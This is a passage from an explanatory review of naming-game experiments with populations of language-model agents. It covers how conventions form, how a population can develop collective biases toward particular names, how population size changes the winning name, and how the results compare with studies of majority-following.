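Their example prompt has a memory of three interactions, in which the agent played M, P and P while its partners played Y, P and J. Under fictitious play, Y, P and J each have b = 1/3, so each scores 150/3 − 50 = 0. Under reinforcement, P has one match and one mismatch, so it scores 50 − 25 = 25.

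| Name | Fictitious play | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 25 |
| Y and J | 0 | 0 |
| M | −50 | −50 |
| The six other letters | −50 | 0 |

Reinforcement picks P. Fictitious play is tied between Y, P and J, and gives no extra credit to P for having produced a match.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared the rules' predictions with Gemini's choices. Their simpler measure counts a prediction as correct if Gemini chose one of the names with the top score. On this measure, both rules did far better than random guessing, even while several names were still in use, and fictitious play was ahead for most of the game. However, when names tie for the top score, a prediction is more likely to count as correct by chance. In the example, a random answer would count as correct 30% of the time for fictitious play and 10% for reinforcement.

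Their stricter measure turns the scores into probabilities, with each name's probability proportional to exp(U(i)/τ), where τ sets how firmly the agent follows the scores. Each rule then receives a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the agent's actual choice, penalizing confident wrong predictions heavily. In the example, with τ = 10, reinforcement's penalty is 0.5 if the agent plays P and 3.0 if it plays J, while fictitious play's is 1.1 in either case. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert fitted τ separately for each rule and run. Fictitious play had the lower average penalty at every memory length, with the widest gap at a memory of two. Reinforcement made firmer predictions and was wrong more often.

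The table from Ashery and colleagues supports the same conclusion for a different model. Suppose an agent plays Q twice, first with a partner who also plays Q and then with one who plays M. Reinforcement would score Q at 25 and M at 0, but Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct played M next 93.6% of the time. Fictitious play doesn't predict this either, because it scores both names at 25. Neither rule gives extra weight to recent interactions, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not test one that does.

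Their prompt may also have helped fictitious play. It told the model to decide from its history which name was "most likely to result in a success in the next round", which is close to telling it to predict its partner's choice. Ashery and colleagues did not tell the model how to use the history.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 histories from interactions 100 to 200 to two other models to check whether the choices were peculiar to Gemini. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 229 cases (95.4%), and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in 226 (94.2%). Random choices would match 10% of the time. By interaction 100 each agent has had about 12 turns, so many of these histories probably had an obvious leading name. The check also used single decisions from Gemini's games, so it doesn't show that populations of the other two models would agree equally fast or choose the same names.

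### How a small lead grows

If agents count their partners' choices, a small lead grows quickly. Suppose there are two names, and each agent has a full window of its last five partners' choices and plays the majority name. If 60% of all choices are Q, about 68% of windows will have a Q majority, so Q's share rises to 68%. It rises to 81% after the windows are next replaced, and to 95% after another replacement. Each replacement takes two and a half population rounds on average, so going from 60% to 95% takes about seven or eight rounds. The calculation treats windows as independent samples and updates them all at once, but the result is compatible with consensus by round 15.

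The population settles on one name because the leading name's lead grows with each set of records. When an agent samples five partners, the probability that most of them used the leading name is higher than that name's share. Once most windows contain only Q, a stray M takes up one entry out of five and soon drops out.

Having ten names to choose from slows the start less than one might expect, because five partners' choices include at least one repeat about 70% of the time even if all ten names are equally common. Most agents therefore have some reason to prefer one name as soon as their windows are full. These preferences differ between agents until chance puts one name ahead.

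### Other models

Flint and colleagues used stored policies for QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 Instruct to simulate two-name games with eleven pairs of words. Small populations often settled within a few population rounds. Nearly all populations agreed, except in a few runs of small QwQ-32B populations choosing between "husband" and "wife", and in large Llama 3.1 populations with two of the pairs.

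Smaller models agree on a name less reliably. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game on twelve models small enough for one consumer graphics card, with 24 agents, ten names and a window of five. Eight of the models, including four Qwen3 models and Gemma 2 9B, formed a convention in every baseline run. Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B did so in 90% of runs, and Qwen1.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B never did within the limit of 3,000 interactions.

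Some of these results depended on prompt wording unrelated to the game's rules. When Bin Tareaf gave agents a self-interested persona, Llama 3.1 8B went from never forming a convention to always forming one. When he wrote the persona as a table instead of a sentence, Phi-3-mini stopped forming conventions altogether. A failure to agree may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model. He acknowledges that the results don't establish how frontier models would behave.

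Llama 3.1 8B did reach agreement in a game closer to the classic one. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, kept the classic speakers and word lists and used a language model only for the hearer's decision. The model sees the hearer's list and the spoken word, and answers yes or no. The agents then update their lists as they would after a classic success or failure. A classic hearer would say yes exactly when the word is on its list, but a language model makes mistakes. Let π be the chance that it says yes to a word on the list and φ the chance that it says yes to a word that isn't. With two words, the lead of A over B then changes as

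d(n_A − n_B)/dt = ½(3π − 2φ − 1) n_AB (n_A − n_B).

With π = 1 and φ = 0, this is the classic equation. Otherwise, a lead grows only if 3π is greater than 1 + 2φ. A lead can therefore grow even when hearers miss many words they know, as long as they rarely accept words they don't know.

The three models that De Nobili and colleagues tested made different mistakes and responded differently to temperature. Mistral 7B behaved almost like a classic hearer at every temperature from 0.05 to 2, and its time to consensus hardly changed. Llama 3.1 8B accepted more unknown words as the temperature rose, and took about four times as long to reach consensus at 2 as at 0.05. Phi-3 14B rarely accepted unknown words but often rejected known ones. With 150 agents, it was slowest to reach consensus at the lowest temperature, where agents accumulated about 34 words each.

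De Nobili and colleagues write that all three models always reached consensus. They also report that low-temperature Phi-3 populations had not reached it after 175,000 interactions (over 1,100 population rounds). The two statements contradict each other for that setting.

### Why the speeds cannot be ranked

Researchers have used different criteria for when a population has reached agreement, so all these models can't be reliably ranked by speed. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), which reuses the policies of Flint and colleagues, adds another criterion.

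| Study | Names available | Test | Unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashery and colleagues | 10 in the standard game | every agent keeps producing the same name; no numerical threshold given for the main runs | population rounds |
| Flint and colleagues | 2 | all agents converge on one name | population rounds |
| Bin Tareaf | 10 | at least 95% of the last 50 interactions match | interactions |
| *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* | 2 | recent success rate above 98% | population rounds |
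| De Nobili and colleagues | 10,000 | one word left across all lists | interactions |
| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert | 10 | number of names in use stays close to its final level | interactions, which they call rounds |

Bin Tareaf's test cannot register agreement before 50 interactions, and Flint and colleagues' test cannot do so before three population rounds, or 72 interactions with 24 agents. A population that matched from its first meeting would therefore get a different time on each test. Six of Bin Tareaf's models registered agreement at exactly 50 interactions when all agents saw the names in the same order, so they may have agreed sooner. When he shuffled the list for each agent, as Ashery and colleagues did, five of the six took between 75 and 129 interactions, or about three to five population rounds. These times alone do not show whether the agents negotiated.

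Whether a population counts as agreeing can also depend on the threshold. If each agent uses a name other than the shared one 2% of the time, the names match in about 96% of interactions. That population meets a 95% threshold but would rarely meet a 98% threshold, however long it played.

The test used by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert measures whether a population has settled, which can happen with several names still in use. A success rate near 1 implies that one name dominates in a well-mixed population, but it is weaker evidence of a shared convention on a network, where neighbours can match nearly every time while distant groups use different names.

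Comparing speeds within a study is safer than comparing them across studies. Within one study, for example, Llama-2-70b-Chat was slower than the other three models. Across studies, even the times reported for the classic game differ widely. Bin Tareaf reports a median of 2,076 interactions for it and concludes that his models agree between 2 and 28 times faster. On the chart by Ashery and colleagues, the classic game takes roughly as long as models that settle within 360 interactions. Scaling down the 10,000-agent run described earlier by the N^(3/2) rule gives only about 150 interactions for 24 agents. Bin Tareaf's test for consensus waits for 50 successful interactions, but this can't explain the gap. Every interaction succeeds once the classic game has reached consensus, so the test adds at most 50. The factor of 2 to 28 probably depends as much on how he set up the classic game as on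 the language models.

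## Which name wins, and why is the outcome lopsided?

Every name in the pool earns the same points for a match, so a population could settle on any of them. Over many runs of the unbiased classic game, each name wins equally often, which is about half the runs with two names and a tenth with ten. In populations of language models, one name often wins more than the others.

Agents can agree on a name by chance even when none of them prefers any name, as Tanaka (2026) explains in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*. In his model, each agent holds a probability for each name. A speaker draws one name from its probabilities, and the listener moves a fraction α of the way towards that name. With α = 0.2, a listener split evenly between Q and M moves to 60% M after hearing M once, which makes it more likely to say M to another agent. If all agents were split 50–50 and speakers could transmit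 the whole split instead of a single name, the tie would last forever.

Tanaka calls this process memetic drift, after the random drift of gene frequencies in biology. Tanaka contrasts it with selection, in which one name has a systematic advantage. Under drift alone, each name wins equally often over many runs. Drift can still produce a clear winner in a single run, so evidence of bias has to come from the same name winning repeatedly.

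### How often M beat Q

Ashery and colleagues had populations of 24 agents choose between the names Q and M, with 40 runs for each of four models. They also asked each model for its first move thousands of times, with no earlier rounds on record.

| Model | First moves that were M | Runs won by M | Two-sided p for the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 2,435 of 5,000 (48.7%) | 40 of 40 | below 0.000001 |
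| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 5,079 of 10,000 (50.8%) | 40 of 40 | below 0.000001 |
| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 5,010 of 10,000 (50.1%) | 36 of 40 | below 0.000001 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5,016 of 10,000 (50.2%) | 26 of 40 | about 0.08 |

(The supplement prints 4,090 first moves of Q for Llama 2. This must be a slip for 4,990, the only figure that fits the reported test result.)

The last column is the probability that 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly, in either direction. Luck can't plausibly explain the three Llama results. The Claude result is much less clear, because a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve. The 95% confidence interval for M's true chance of winning runs from about 48% to 79%.

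Ashery and colleagues count Claude among the models with a bias towards M, but 26 wins out of 40 is weak evidence for or against a bias. Even if M won 65% of the time in the long run, a test on 40 runs would miss the usual 5% significance threshold more than half the time.

The researchers tried three more pairs with Llama-3-70B-Instruct. X beat Y and Alice beat Bob in all 40 runs, but F beat J in only 24 of 40. A fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 27% of the time, so the F and J result isn't good evidence of a bias, although Ashery and colleagues list it as one. With the same model and rules, the bias can apparently be total for one pair of letters and close to zero for another.

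In all four pairs, the more frequent winner also comes first alphabetically. Four pairs are too few to rule out coincidence, and the pattern doesn't hold for other words. In the later study by Flint and colleagues, Llama 3.1 populations preferred "Mexican" to "American" and "his" to "her".

The wins were also uneven in the standard game with ten letters, and the favourites differed between models. Ashery and colleagues report no significance test for these wins, and some of the samples are small. If all ten letters were equally likely to win, each would average 2.7 wins in the 27 Claude runs, but the most successful letter would often win five or six times by chance.

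### Preferences before any play

One possible source of a lopsided outcome is individual bias, an agent's preference among names before it has any memory of play. The clearest case is the letter A, which agents preferred from the start and which won all 20 runs when Ashery and colleagues offered the whole alphabet.

In the standard pool of ten letters, which doesn't include A, agents running on the two Llama 3 models still favoured some letters on their first move. Llama 2 and Claude showed no significant preference, in 4,500 and 10,000 trials respectively. Yet with all four models, some letters won more often than others, including letters that had looked less popular at the start. The researchers call such a tendency in a population a collective bias when it goes beyond what one would expect from the agents' individual preferences.

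The Q and M results are the best test of whether collective bias needs individual bias, because none of the four models had a significant preference on the first move. Any preference is probably small because the samples were large, though a non-significant result doesn't prove that a model is perfectly neutral. For Llama 3.1, the 95% interval for the chance of opening with M runs from about 49.8% to 51.8%.

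Even the top of that range is too small to explain 40 wins out of 40. If each of 24 agents independently opened with M 51.8% of the time, M would start ahead in only about 49% of populations, and another 16% would start tied. This explanation fits Llama-3-70B-Instruct even less well, since its agents opened with Q slightly more often than M, and M still won every run.

Small preferences could still decide the outcome if populations magnify them. Ashery and colleagues simulated the two-name classic game with 24 agents and a fixed preference for one name, and they describe convergence on that name as inevitable even when the bias is small. However, they changed the preference in steps of five percentage points, which is far more than any preference they measured for Q or M. "Inevitable" is also too strong, because chance can still outweigh a weak preference in a group this small.

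### How a preference appears during play

The other source of bias arises once agents have something to remember. Ashery and colleagues traced it by tabulating how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct chooses in its first three interactions. The average probability of M changes as follows:

| Interaction | Records averaged | Average probability of M |
|---|---|---|
| First | the empty record | 0.508 |
| Second | 4 | 0.487 |
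| Third | 8 | 0.563 |

After one interaction, an agent's record can take four forms, because the agent and its partner each played Q or M. Both names are about equally common at this point, so the four forms are about equally likely and a plain average over them is reasonable. After two interactions there are 16 possible records, but only eight are common, because agents nearly always repeat a name that matched and switch after a mismatch. The third average covers those eight.

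At the second interaction, agents slightly favor Q. After a mismatch, they switch to their partner's name 99.5% of the time when that name is Q and 95.1% of the time when it is M. The overall average of 0.487 doesn't differ significantly from 0.5 (p = 0.110).

By the third interaction the advantage has moved to M. To see why, compare each record with its mirror image, in which every Q becomes an M and every M a Q. An agent that was indifferent to the letters themselves would follow its latest partner equally often in both versions. Llama 3.1 doesn't:

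| The agent's two interactions | Plays M if the latest partner played M | Plays Q if the latest partner played Q | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches | 84.8% | 45.1% | 39.7 |
| A match, then a mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% | 9.5 |
| A mismatch, then a match | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.4 |
| Two matches | 99.9% | 98.9% | 1.0 |

The gaps add up to 50.6 points, which raises the average probability of M across eight records from 50% to 56.3%. Nearly four fifths of the increase comes from the first row.

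The agents in that row have failed to match twice. One played M when its partner played Q, then Q when its next partner played M. The other had the same two rounds in reverse order. In both records, each name appears once among the agent's own choices and once among its partners' choices, and neither has earned a match, so the agent has no points-based reason to prefer either name. Llama 3.1 chooses M 84.8% of the time in the first case and 54.9% in the second, or about 70% on average. When the record clearly favors one name, the model chooses that name almost regardless of which letter it is.

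If all choices were evenly split, about a quarter of agents would have two mismatches at this stage. Their preference for M then affects everyone else, because each M they play goes into a partner's record. If 56% of a population's choices were M, about 62% of full memory windows would have an M majority, by the arithmetic in the previous section, even if the agents had no further preference for M. Ashery and colleagues consider the table a conservative estimate of the bias, since in a real run some partners have already played more often and lean further towards M.

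Because Q briefly has the advantage, a short test could easily mislead. Ashery and colleagues point out that anyone predicting the winner from the second interaction, with all four records equally likely, would have picked Q. Predicting M requires knowing how the model responds to longer records and how often each record occurs during the game.

The agents count as unbiased because the researchers' definition covers only their first move. The 84.8% and 45.1% come from one model responding to written histories, and a researcher could measure them without running a population. In that sense, the asymmetry already exists in the individual agent. The population supplies the histories. It determines which records become common, and it turns one agent's tie-break into evidence for the next. The claim that individually unbiased agents produce a biased group is correct under the researchers' definition,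 but the agents do not treat Q and M alike.

### Letters, wording and training

Shuffling the list rules out the order of the names as the cause of the bias. Ashery and colleagues also examined whether the bias came from the particular letters, the wording of the prompt, or instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests instead of continuing a text.

To remove familiar associations, the researchers replaced the letters with random six-character strings of digits and upper-case and lower-case letters. They kept a pair of strings only if agents with empty records chose almost evenly between them. The choices had to be within 0.005 of an even split in Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With two names, this allows a split of roughly 50.7 to 49.3 at most. In 20 runs for each pair, populations of Llama-3-70B-Instruct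 still favoured some strings over others.

Random strings also produced a bias under the narrative and bullet-point prompts, so the bias is unlikely to be an accident of one pair of letters or one phrasing. However, all these runs used the same model, and both alternative prompts kept the payoffs and the fiction of a game with a single partner.

For the third test, the researchers used Llama-3.1-70B without instruction tuning. This version chose Q over M 52.5% of the time on its first move, so they again searched for a neutral pair of random strings and found XtmT2C and hsa1P6. The probability of choosing hsa1P6 rose from 50.6% with an empty record to 63.0% at the second interaction. They report 59.2% for the third interaction, although the plain average of the 16 probabilities they list is 62.7%. Both figures are well above half, and Ashery and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning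 is not the cause of the bias.

That conclusion is reasonable for the preference itself, but the untuned model plays very differently. It leaned towards hsa1P6 after all four possible first interactions, even after a successful match on XtmT2C, when it switched 53.4% of the time. The tuned model almost never abandoned a name that had just worked, and its bias appears mainly when its record is ambiguous. The researchers tabulated the untuned model's choices but didn't report any populations of it playing the game, and agents that drop a successful name so readily might not form a convention at all.

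### Amplified, created and reversed preferences

Letters and random strings have little meaning, so Flint and colleagues used words that earlier research had linked to social bias in language models. Their eleven pairs include "man" and "woman", "Black" and "White", "old" and "young", and "short" and "tall". For each pair and each of four models, they simulated 1,000 populations of 24 agents. They compared how likely an agent was to open with each word to the share of populations that settled on it. Like Ashery and colleagues, they call the word that usually wins the strong word and the other the weak word.

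These simulations drew on stored policies instead of querying the models live, so their accuracy depends on the policies. Flint and colleagues checked Phi-4's policy for "his" and "her" against 1,000 live answers for each of 64 possible histories. The policy differed significantly from the live answers for four of the histories at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. Live populations for three combinations of model and word pair also gave results close to the simulated ones.

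They found three patterns, each of which appeared in both Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o populations:

| Pattern | Word pair | Preference on the first move | Usual winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified | American, Mexican | Mexican | Mexican |
| Created | White, African | none | African |
| Reversed | straight, gay | straight | gay |

In the amplified case, the group exaggerates a preference its members already had. In the created case, the members start out neutral, as with Q and M. In the reversed case, the population usually settles on the word its members were less likely to choose at first.

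The classic game with a fixed preference can only amplify that preference, because nothing in its rules can create or reverse one. Flint and colleagues know of no standard model of this kind that produces the other two patterns. Language models can produce them because their preference changes with their record. Llama 3.1 went from slightly preferring M to slightly preferring Q and back within three interactions. If later preferences outweigh the first one, they can create a favourite or reverse an existing preference.

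The four models differed in how strongly their populations favoured one word. Llama 3.1 populations settled on the same word in nearly every run for most pairs, while GPT-4o populations showed only mild favouritism at this size, though the bias grows with the number of agents. Qwen QwQ-32B's first moves were close to neutral, but its populations showed mild to strong favouritism depending on the pair. Phi-4 came closest to the biased classic game but still differed strongly from it for five of the eleven pairs.

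Flint and colleagues also tested whether bare word choices were responsible by letting agents add brief reasons, which became part of their partners' records. Neutral agents could still develop a shared favourite. The researchers have not yet established whether reversals still occur when agents give reasons.

The agents were matching labels that referred to nothing in the game, so the winning names don't directly reveal social attitudes. A population that settles on "gay", for example, has expressed no view about gay people. Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment" to mean a mismatch between first preferences and group outcomes, not a conflict with human values.

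Researchers suggest that first-move preferences may reflect patterns in the training text, and that later training and the wording of the prompt probably contribute too, but their experiments can't separate these causes. Critics have attributed the earlier results to what the models had already learned. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds that some names won more often than others even when individual agents started out unbiased.

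A model's first choice can be a poor predictor of the name its population settles on. All four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his" when their records were empty, but Qwen and Phi-4 populations tended to settle on "her", and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 populations on "his".

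## What changes as the population grows?

Populations of 24 GPT-4o agents favour one of two words only mildly, but populations of 1,000 can settle on the same word in practically every run. Establishing this with live models would be very expensive. Each interaction takes two calls to the model, so one population round with 10,000 agents takes 20,000 calls and a run of 20 rounds takes 400,000. A thousand runs, enough to estimate how often each word wins, would take 400 million. Flint and colleagues replaced nearly all of these calls with a lookup table.

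### Replacing the model with a table

An agent's choice depends on its record, so the table needs one entry for every record an agent could have. With two names, each remembered interaction has four possible forms, so a record of h interactions can take 4ʰ forms. Agents start with an empty record and fill it up to the memory window H, which gives a total of

1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4ᴴ = (4ᴴ⁺¹ − 1)/3.

For H = 5, the total is 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365. The payoffs and the score add no entries because the names determine them.

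For each record, Flint and colleagues assembled the usual prompt and took the model's raw scores for the two permitted names at the point in the answer where the name belongs. They then turned these scores into probabilities at the usual temperature of 0.5. Ignoring all other tokens matches the live procedure, in which they discard any answer in the wrong format and ask again.

The finished table is the model's policy for that pair of names. To simulate an interaction, the program picks two agents at random, looks up their records, draws a name for each using the probabilities in the table, and updates both records. This requires no model calls, so it takes about as little computation as an interaction in the classic game. The simulations ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir's announcement for City St George's, University of London.

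The method is practical only for short lists of names. With ten names, an interaction can take 100 forms, and the table would need 10,101,010,101 entries. Filling it at one prompt per second would take 320 years. Three names would need only 66,430 entries, but Flint and colleagues used only two. For the standard ten-letter game, the live runs with up to 200 agents remain the best evidence on the effect of population size.

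The table also assumes that the record is the only part of the prompt that affects a model's answer. But the prompt also gives the round number, and a model with the same five interactions on record might answer differently in round 60 than in round 6.

### Checking the table against live models

The comparison with live answers in the previous section used records of three interactions, not five. The table and the live model differed significantly for 4 of the 64 histories, but Flint and colleagues report that even in those cases the differences were small and both favoured the same word.

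The live populations gave results close to the simulated ones. They covered three combinations at various sizes: Phi-4 with "her" and "his", Phi-4 with "husband" and "wife", and Llama 3.1 with "straight" and "gay". Each live result comes from only 50 runs for Phi-4 and 20 for Llama 3.1, so the standard error can reach 7 percentage points for Phi-4 and 11 for Llama 3.1. These checks would therefore reveal large errors in the table but not small ones. They also didn't include GPT-4o or QwQ-32B populations.

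A small error in a simulation matters most in large populations, where even a weak preference for one word can decide every run. The simulation is therefore most likely to pick the wrong winner when the models prefer the two words almost equally.

### The favourite wins more often

For every model and word pair, the strong name's share of wins rises with the number of agents. Above some threshold, every run that reaches consensus ends on the strong name. The threshold varies widely. Llama 3.1 populations choosing between "short" and "tall" are predictable with just two agents, while QwQ-32B populations choosing between "Black" and "White" still produce both outcomes up to about 10,000 agents.

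GPT-4o's choice between "White" and "African" shows the change in detail. Single agents are neutral between the two words at first. Flint and colleagues collected 100,000 runs that reached consensus at each of four sizes:

| Agents (N) | Runs won by "African" | Rough estimate (explained below) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 64% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 74% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) | 100% (rounded) |

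The October 2025 preprint gave 62.6% for the smallest population. The results are rounded to three significant figures, so "White" could have won at most about 50 of the 100,000 runs with 1,000 agents.

A rough estimate, which isn't part of the study, shows why the numbers rise this way. If neutral agents choose their first words at random, one word's early lead over the other has a standard deviation of 1/√N, which is 32 percentage points for 10 agents, 10 points for 100 and about 3 points for 1,000. If later play favours "African", so that "White" wins only with an early lead of more than 20 points, "White" wins often with 10 agents, about once in 44 runs with 100, and practically never with 1,000. The 20-point threshold was chosen to fit the data, but this single value comes close to all four results.

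The same reasoning helps explain why the thresholds are so far apart. If "White" needs a lead of 20 points, "African" wins 99.9% of runs once there are about 240 agents. If the weak name needs a lead of only 3 points, the strong name needs about 10,600 agents to win as often. The required population is inversely proportional to the square of the required lead, so modest differences between policies produce large differences in the threshold.

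A threshold measured this way also depends on the number of runs. If the weak name wins none of 1,000 runs, its true chance of winning could still be about 0.3%, so it might win at least once with more runs.

Population size can also change which word agents favour. In Llama 3.1 populations, the favourite switches from "straight" to "gay" only with six or more agents. The general pattern of growing certainty also held at other temperatures, with equal rewards and penalties, and when agents exchanged brief reasons for their choices.

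### How long agreement takes

The time to consensus changes with size too, and it shows how much of the outcome is due to chance.

In populations of a few agents, luck in the first moves largely determines which word gets ahead. A word with a small lead soon fills most of the records, and the population agrees within a few rounds. Either word can win, but the agents' initial preference influences the first moves, so the result tends to follow that preference. This fits the Llama 3.1 case, where very small groups do not show the reversal.

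In medium-sized populations, an early lead is rarely large enough to produce consensus at once. The policy pulls the population towards the strong word, but chance can still push it the other way. Some runs reach consensus quickly while others stay mixed for a long time, so the distribution of consensus times has a single peak and a long tail. The most common consensus time grows with the logarithm of the population size N, as it does in the classic two-name game.

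As populations grow further, runs won by the weak word start to take longer than runs won by the strong word, because they have to go against the pull toward the strong word for longer. Once populations are large enough, the weak word stops winning. The typical time to consensus then levels off, and nearly all runs take about the same time.

This levelling off differs from the unbiased classic game, where the time to consensus keeps growing with ln N because a word gains its early lead only by chance. A policy that favours one word biases the population towards it, and this bias does not shrink as N grows. The test for consensus also matters, because Flint and colleagues require 98% of the last 3N interactions to match and so don't have to wait for the last few agents.

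### An equation for very large populations

To explain why large populations become predictable, Flint and colleagues derived what physicists call a mean-field equation. It replaces random meetings with their average effect, which is exact in the limit of an infinite population. Let x_k be the share of agents whose record is in state k. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j).

There is one such equation for each of the 1,365 states.

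- The term −x_k covers agents leaving state k. Every agent that plays gets a new line in its record, so it leaves its old state.
- The product xᵢ xⱼ is the chance that an agent in state i meets one in state j.
- P_k(i, j) is the chance that this meeting puts the first agent into state k. The sums add up all the ways of arriving there, including the case where the new record is identical to the old one.

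One unit of t is one turn per agent, or half a population round.

The policy determines P_k(i, j). For example, in a simpler game where agents remember only one interaction, suppose an agent last played Q against a partner's M, and its policy now gives Q a probability of 5%. It meets an agent that last matched on Q and plays Q with probability 99%. The first agent's new record will show M for itself and Q for its partner with probability 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. The other three possible records have a combined probability of about 6%.

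All agents begin with empty records, so the equation has one starting point and one path from it, which means an infinite population can reach only one outcome. A finite population deviates from this path by amounts of order 1/√N, and the weak name wins only if a deviation moves the population far enough from the path.

### Which agreements are stable?

The shares stop changing at a fixed point of the equation. Consensus on Q is a fixed point if an agent whose record contains only Q always plays Q, because every new record is then identical to the old one. Consensus on M is also a fixed point. Flint and colleagues tested whether a population close to one of these points returns to it.

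Suppose nearly all records contain only Q, but an agent plays a stray M. That M stays in the player's and the partner's records for five turns each. Strays die out and the consensus is stable if each one leads on average to fewer than one further M in that time, but they multiply and the consensus breaks down if the average is above one.

The formal test keeps only the terms of the equation that are proportional to the small share of disturbed records. Such a disturbance evolves as a combination of terms of the form e^(λt), where each λ is an eigenvalue of the matrix that describes the simplified system. The largest λ decides the matter. A negative value means that every small disturbance shrinks, and a positive value means that some disturbance grows. These are some of the values in Flint and colleagues' preprint:

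| Model and pair | Largest λ near consensus on the first word | Largest λ near consensus on the second word | Large populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, White/African | −0.616 | −0.918 | agree on "African" |
| Llama 3.1, White/African | +0.433 | −0.453 | agree on "African" |
| Llama 3.1, less/more | +0.207 | +0.169 | often fail to agree |
| Llama 3.1, old/young | 0 | +0.048 | often fail to agree |
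| Llama 3.1, husband/wife | +0.092 | 0 | agree |

"African" wins for different reasons in the first two rows. In Llama 3.1 populations, consensus on "White" is unstable, so even a population that had nearly reached it would move away. In GPT-4o populations, both agreements are stable. Each has a basin of attraction, the set of mixtures from which the population moves towards it, and a large population that starts with empty records enters the basin of "African". A large GPT-4o population that had already settled on "White" would stay there. Both agreements are stable for all eleven pairs with GPT-4o, and also with Phi-4, so in these cases the winner is certain only for populations that start with empty records.

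With "less" and "more", Llama 3.1 populations have no stable agreement. When nearly every agent uses one of the words, the other spreads, so the population stays mixed. A small population can still reach consensus, because chance can fill every record with the same word, but this becomes less likely as the number of agents grows.

The test is less conclusive for "old" and "young". Consensus on "young" is unstable, but the eigenvalue for "old" is zero to within rounding error, so it's unclear whether small disturbances grow or shrink. Llama 3.1 has the same combination of eigenvalues for "husband" and "wife", yet those populations do agree. The eigenvalues alone therefore don't explain why populations fail to agree on "old" or "young". Solving the full equation numerically does predict a lasting mixture of the two, which matches the simulations.

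### When every agent sees the whole group

A different experiment, in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), found that larger groups have more trouble agreeing. The agents start evenly split between two opinions, labelled k and z. At each step, the simulation picks one agent and shows it a list of all the others, described as "your friends", with their current opinions. The agent then chooses which opinion it wants to support. It earns no points and sees neither its past choices nor its own current opinion. The simulation also swaps the two labels at random, so a preference for one letter can't decide the outcome.

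The researchers measured how strongly agents follow the majority. Let m be the lead of the first opinion, from −1 to +1. For nearly all of the ten models they tested, the chance of choosing the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where β is the "majority force". At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and a very large β means that it always joins the majority. With the group size fixed, a lasting majority can form only if β is above 1.

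Complete agreement needs a larger β. In a unanimous group, an agent still picks the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents will therefore have about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at any time, which is less than one only if β is above ½ ln N. This required β rises slowly with group size, but the measured β fell with group size for most models. The two are equal at the critical group size, beyond which the time needed for full agreement grows exponentially.

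In the April 2025 version of the study, De Marzo and colleagues put this size limit at about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000. In one simulation, they split any group that failed to agree into its two camps and let each continue separately. A group of 150 Llama 3 70B agents split repeatedly until the resulting groups were small enough to agree. *Science Advances* published the final version in 2026 under the title *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

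These limits contrast sharply with results from the naming game, even for the same models. Populations of 200 Llama 3 70B agents agreed in the live naming games run by Ashery and colleagues, and populations of 1,000 GPT-4o agents agreed in the simulations.

| | Naming game | Opinions of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent sees | its own last five interactions | the current opinion of every other agent |
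| Length of the prompt | independent of N once the record is full | grows with N |
| Points | +100 for a match, −50 for a mismatch | none |
| Test for agreement | 98% of the last 3N interactions match | every agent has the same opinion |
| Effect of more agents | the winner becomes more certain | full agreement becomes impractical for most models |

Part of the contrast comes from how agreement is measured. Even if each agent is equally reliable, unanimity is harder to achieve in a larger group, but a 98% match rate is not. By the formula above, a GPT-4o group at its critical size of 80 would typically have about 99% of its agents on one side, and a Llama 3 70B group of 30 about 96%. A group that passes its critical size therefore doesn't fall into disorder unless β drops below 1, as it did for some models in larger groups.

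The information that agents receive could explain why β drops. A naming-game agent considers at most five interactions, whatever the population size. Its policy stays the same, so a larger population only reduces the role of chance. In the other experiment, agents see a list of everyone's choices, which gets longer as the population grows, and the model's response to the same percentage lead can change. A short record is also easier to follow because it is more often unanimous. When 98% of choices are Q, about nine in ten samples of five partners contain only Q, while an agent that sees all 1,000 choices sees about 20 that differ.

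These models may therefore agree more easily when they see less of the group. Flint and colleagues also consider access to the full state of the population the essential difference between the two settings. However, the experiments also differ in their points, their wording and the agents' knowledge of their own past choices, and neither study varied the information alone. A test that isolated its effect would keep the second prompt and show each agent only five randomly chosen opinions.

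### Is the long list hard to read?

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that models follow the majority weakly because of the prompt's social framing, not because they lose count in long lists. They showed the same models sequences of the letters k and z and asked only which was more frequent. In the harder version, where between 40% and 60% of the letters were k, Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell slightly, from 80.5% with 51 letters to 74.5% with 501. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which failed to reach agreement even in small groups, scored 80% with 501 letters, higher than GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

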